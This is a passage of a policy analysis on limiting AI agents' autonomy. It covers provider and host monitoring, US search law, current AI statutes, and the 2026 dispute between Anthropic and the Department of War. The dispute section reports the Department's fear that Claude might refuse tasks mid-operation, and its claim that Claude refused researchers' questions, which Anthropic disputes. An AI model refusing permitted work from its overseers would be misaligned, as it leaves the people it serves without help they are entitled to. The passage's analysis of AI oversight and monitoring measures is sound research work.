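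Hosts could avoid most of this by acting only on reports. A model provider, a victim or a court would identify a machine, and the host would disconnect it without looking inside. American copyright law already works roughly like this for websites. But a competitor could use a false report to take a shop offline, so the rule would need penalties for false reports and a quick appeal. Agents that nobody reported would also keep running.

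### Reading prompts or inspecting machines

A model provider that reads an agent's requests also sees information from people who aren't its customers. If the agent sorts a lawyer's email, the provider receives messages from clients who never accepted the provider's terms. Ansari cites legal research on the privacy problems of compute governance and argues that these problems are more serious for individual requests than for training runs, because requests directly reveal what users are doing.

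A copy of a rented machine would reveal even more, and records of its traffic would reveal much less. The table compares four kinds of check. Its last column extends Lu's reasoning about training runs on rented hardware to agents.

| Check | What it exposes | Do companies do it already? | Likely position under the US Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider counts requests and tokens | How much a customer uses, and when | Yes, for billing | Probably unprotected |
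| Provider reads prompts and tool results | Whatever the scaffold sends, including other people's messages | Yes, mostly with automated classifiers | Unsettled |
| Host records hours and connections | How long a machine runs and what it contacts | Hours yes, connections in part | Probably unprotected |
| Host copies memory and disk | Everything on the machine | Not routinely | Probably a search, if a law requires it |

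### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A company may search its customers' files for its own reasons, and the police can then look at what it found. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts treat the search as a government search, and the Amendment applies.

Lu explains that the Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, so lower courts have developed their own. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others ask whether the government compelled the search.

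Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not an agent of the government when it scanned users' files, because no statute compelled the scanning. In a case about Facebook, the company's statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough to show that it was not a government agent.

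Lu concludes that a law could probably require hosts to report what they already know, but that a duty to search encrypted or private data could make them agents of the state. Hosts would find it hard to claim that they were searching for their own business purposes, because none of the three large clouds is publicly known to examine the content of the models its customers train.

If this reasoning also holds for agents, it favours model providers. OpenAI and Anthropic already run classifiers on requests to enforce their own terms, so they could show that they had their own reason for scanning before any law required it. A host that began copying memory the month a statute took effect could not. The advantage would shrink if the statute specified exactly what providers must search for.

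Automated checks also create a difficulty because appeals courts disagree about whether the police may open a file without a warrant when a computer has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. Lu reports that two courts have allowed this and two, including the Ninth Circuit, have not. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system, no employee sees the flagged text. This protects customers' privacy, but it would leave investigators in the Ninth Circuit with no employee's search to rely on.

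Companies might argue that customers consented by accepting the terms of service. One court agreed in a case about Microsoft's file storage. Another held that an internet provider's right to access its customers' emails did not end their expectation of privacy. Lu thinks the large clouds' terms are probably too vague to count as consent, since none says the company will monitor content for the police.

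Orin Kerr, a law professor, disputes Lu's premise that encryption can create a constitutional expectation of privacy. He contends that encrypting data is like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu replies that a key keeps outsiders out, as a lock does, and that the Supreme Court has since given stronger protection to phones and location records. No court has settled the question for data in the cloud. Lu also argues that forcing a host to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of speech.

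Relying on usage figures is legally much safer. Courts have generally not protected records that a company keeps for ordinary business, such as the phone numbers a customer dials, and Lu expects them to treat records of computing use the same way. A rate limit requires only these records. A cap on consecutive tool calls also requires the provider to read the structure of a request, though not its meaning. If the provider simply refuses calls beyond the cap, the government receives no data about anyone.

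### What the law requires as of December 2026

None of the main AI laws limits how long an agent may run or requires a person to approve its actions, at either the API provider or the hosting provider.

| Who | Main duties | Do they limit agents' autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models (EU AI Act) | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | No |
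| The same, for the most powerful models | Also test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | Only if the developer chooses a limit as its way of reducing risk |
| Companies that use high-risk AI systems (EU AI Act) | Assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs | Yes, in part, but not before December 2027 |
| Large frontier developers (California) | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | No |
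| Signatories of the White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, and the accord is voluntary |
| Hosts | No duties specific to agents | No |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk. Ansari points out that this threshold ignores the computation a model uses after training, so a weaker model in a good scaffold can fall below it. The EU's code of practice for developers of these models lists loss of control among the systemic risks, but largely lets the developers choose their own safeguards.

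The duties on companies that use AI come closer to an autonomy restriction. They require oversight by a competent person with the authority to intervene, much as Passi and Singh recommend. However, they cover only uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so they would not normally apply to a coding agent that runs all night. The EU has also postponed them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

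California's law, in force since January 2026, comes close to naming unsupervised agents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the law only requires developers to explain how they assess and reduce such risks. New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

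Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud providers, did not. American rules for hosts concern who rents computing power, and the broadest, on identifying foreign customers, is still a proposal.

Cihon argued in *Chilling autonomy* (2024) that governments can already use laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. For example, a company that has to pay when its agent misleads a customer has a reason to let an employee check the agent's messages. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

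Liability falls mainly on the company that uses the agent, which knows better than any model provider or host whether a person is really checking the agent's actions. But it works only after something has gone wrong, and only if the victim can find the defendant and the defendant can afford to pay, so it would do little about an anonymous operator with an open-weight model. A cautious company might also respond by adding approval buttons that shift the blame to its employees.

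### The dispute over autonomous weapons

A dispute in 2026 shows what can happen when a model provider limits autonomy on its own authority. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

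In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic offered to work with the Department on reliability and, if the Department preferred another supplier, to help with the transition.

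Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. His department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

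The government argued that a company must not be able to overrule commanders. In April, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Department of War also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the Department's evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. In his statement, Amodei says that Anthropic never objected to particular operations, so the two sides disagree about the facts as well as the principle.

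The Department's account of the restrictions is also disputed. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState, an outlet sympathetic to the administration, reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

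#### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept three red lines, including no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because its models run only in the cloud, and autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself (edge deployment). It adds that it runs and updates its own classifiers and that engineers with security clearance stay involved.

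The cloud argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working while an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for slower weapons with a reliable connection, because a model in the cloud can still send tool calls to a weapon. The limit then depends on OpenAI recognising the request.

The contract is also narrower than the red line. It forbids independent control of autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control of a particular weapon, the clause would not forbid independent control of it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the other rules.

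OpenAI had a commercial interest in showing that its deal was safer than a rival's. But it also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Department could still stop buying Claude, but it could not punish Anthropic for its position.

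On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The statute at issue in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held these irrelevant because the company had deliberately trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. It also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public views on AI safety.

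Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision.

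### Should a company have this power?

The government has a good argument that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A commander who relies on Claude needs to know before an operation what it will refuse to do, and a company could set its limits badly or change them at a bad time. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company stated its two limits openly, and that a supplier doesn't command the army by declining to sell it something.

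The power a company gains by refusing depends on whether the customer has alternatives. By 1 May the Department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it couldn't stop the Department from trying another company's model. A refusal would be much closer to a veto if only one company could do the job.

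The government's response may matter more for autonomy restrictions than the refusal did. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Those suppliers might include OpenAI, whose classifiers could also block a request mid-operation. Providers that sell to the government now have a reason to avoid limits that the law doesn't require.

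A law that set the same limits for every provider would remove much of this problem, because no company would have to choose between its own rule and a customer's demands. It would also give the decision to elected politicians, who might exempt the armed forces, as the EU's AI Act does for systems used only for military purposes.

The dispute also depended on a control that hosts don't have. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A host could have cut the Department off from its machines, but it could not have supplied a model that refused particular tasks.
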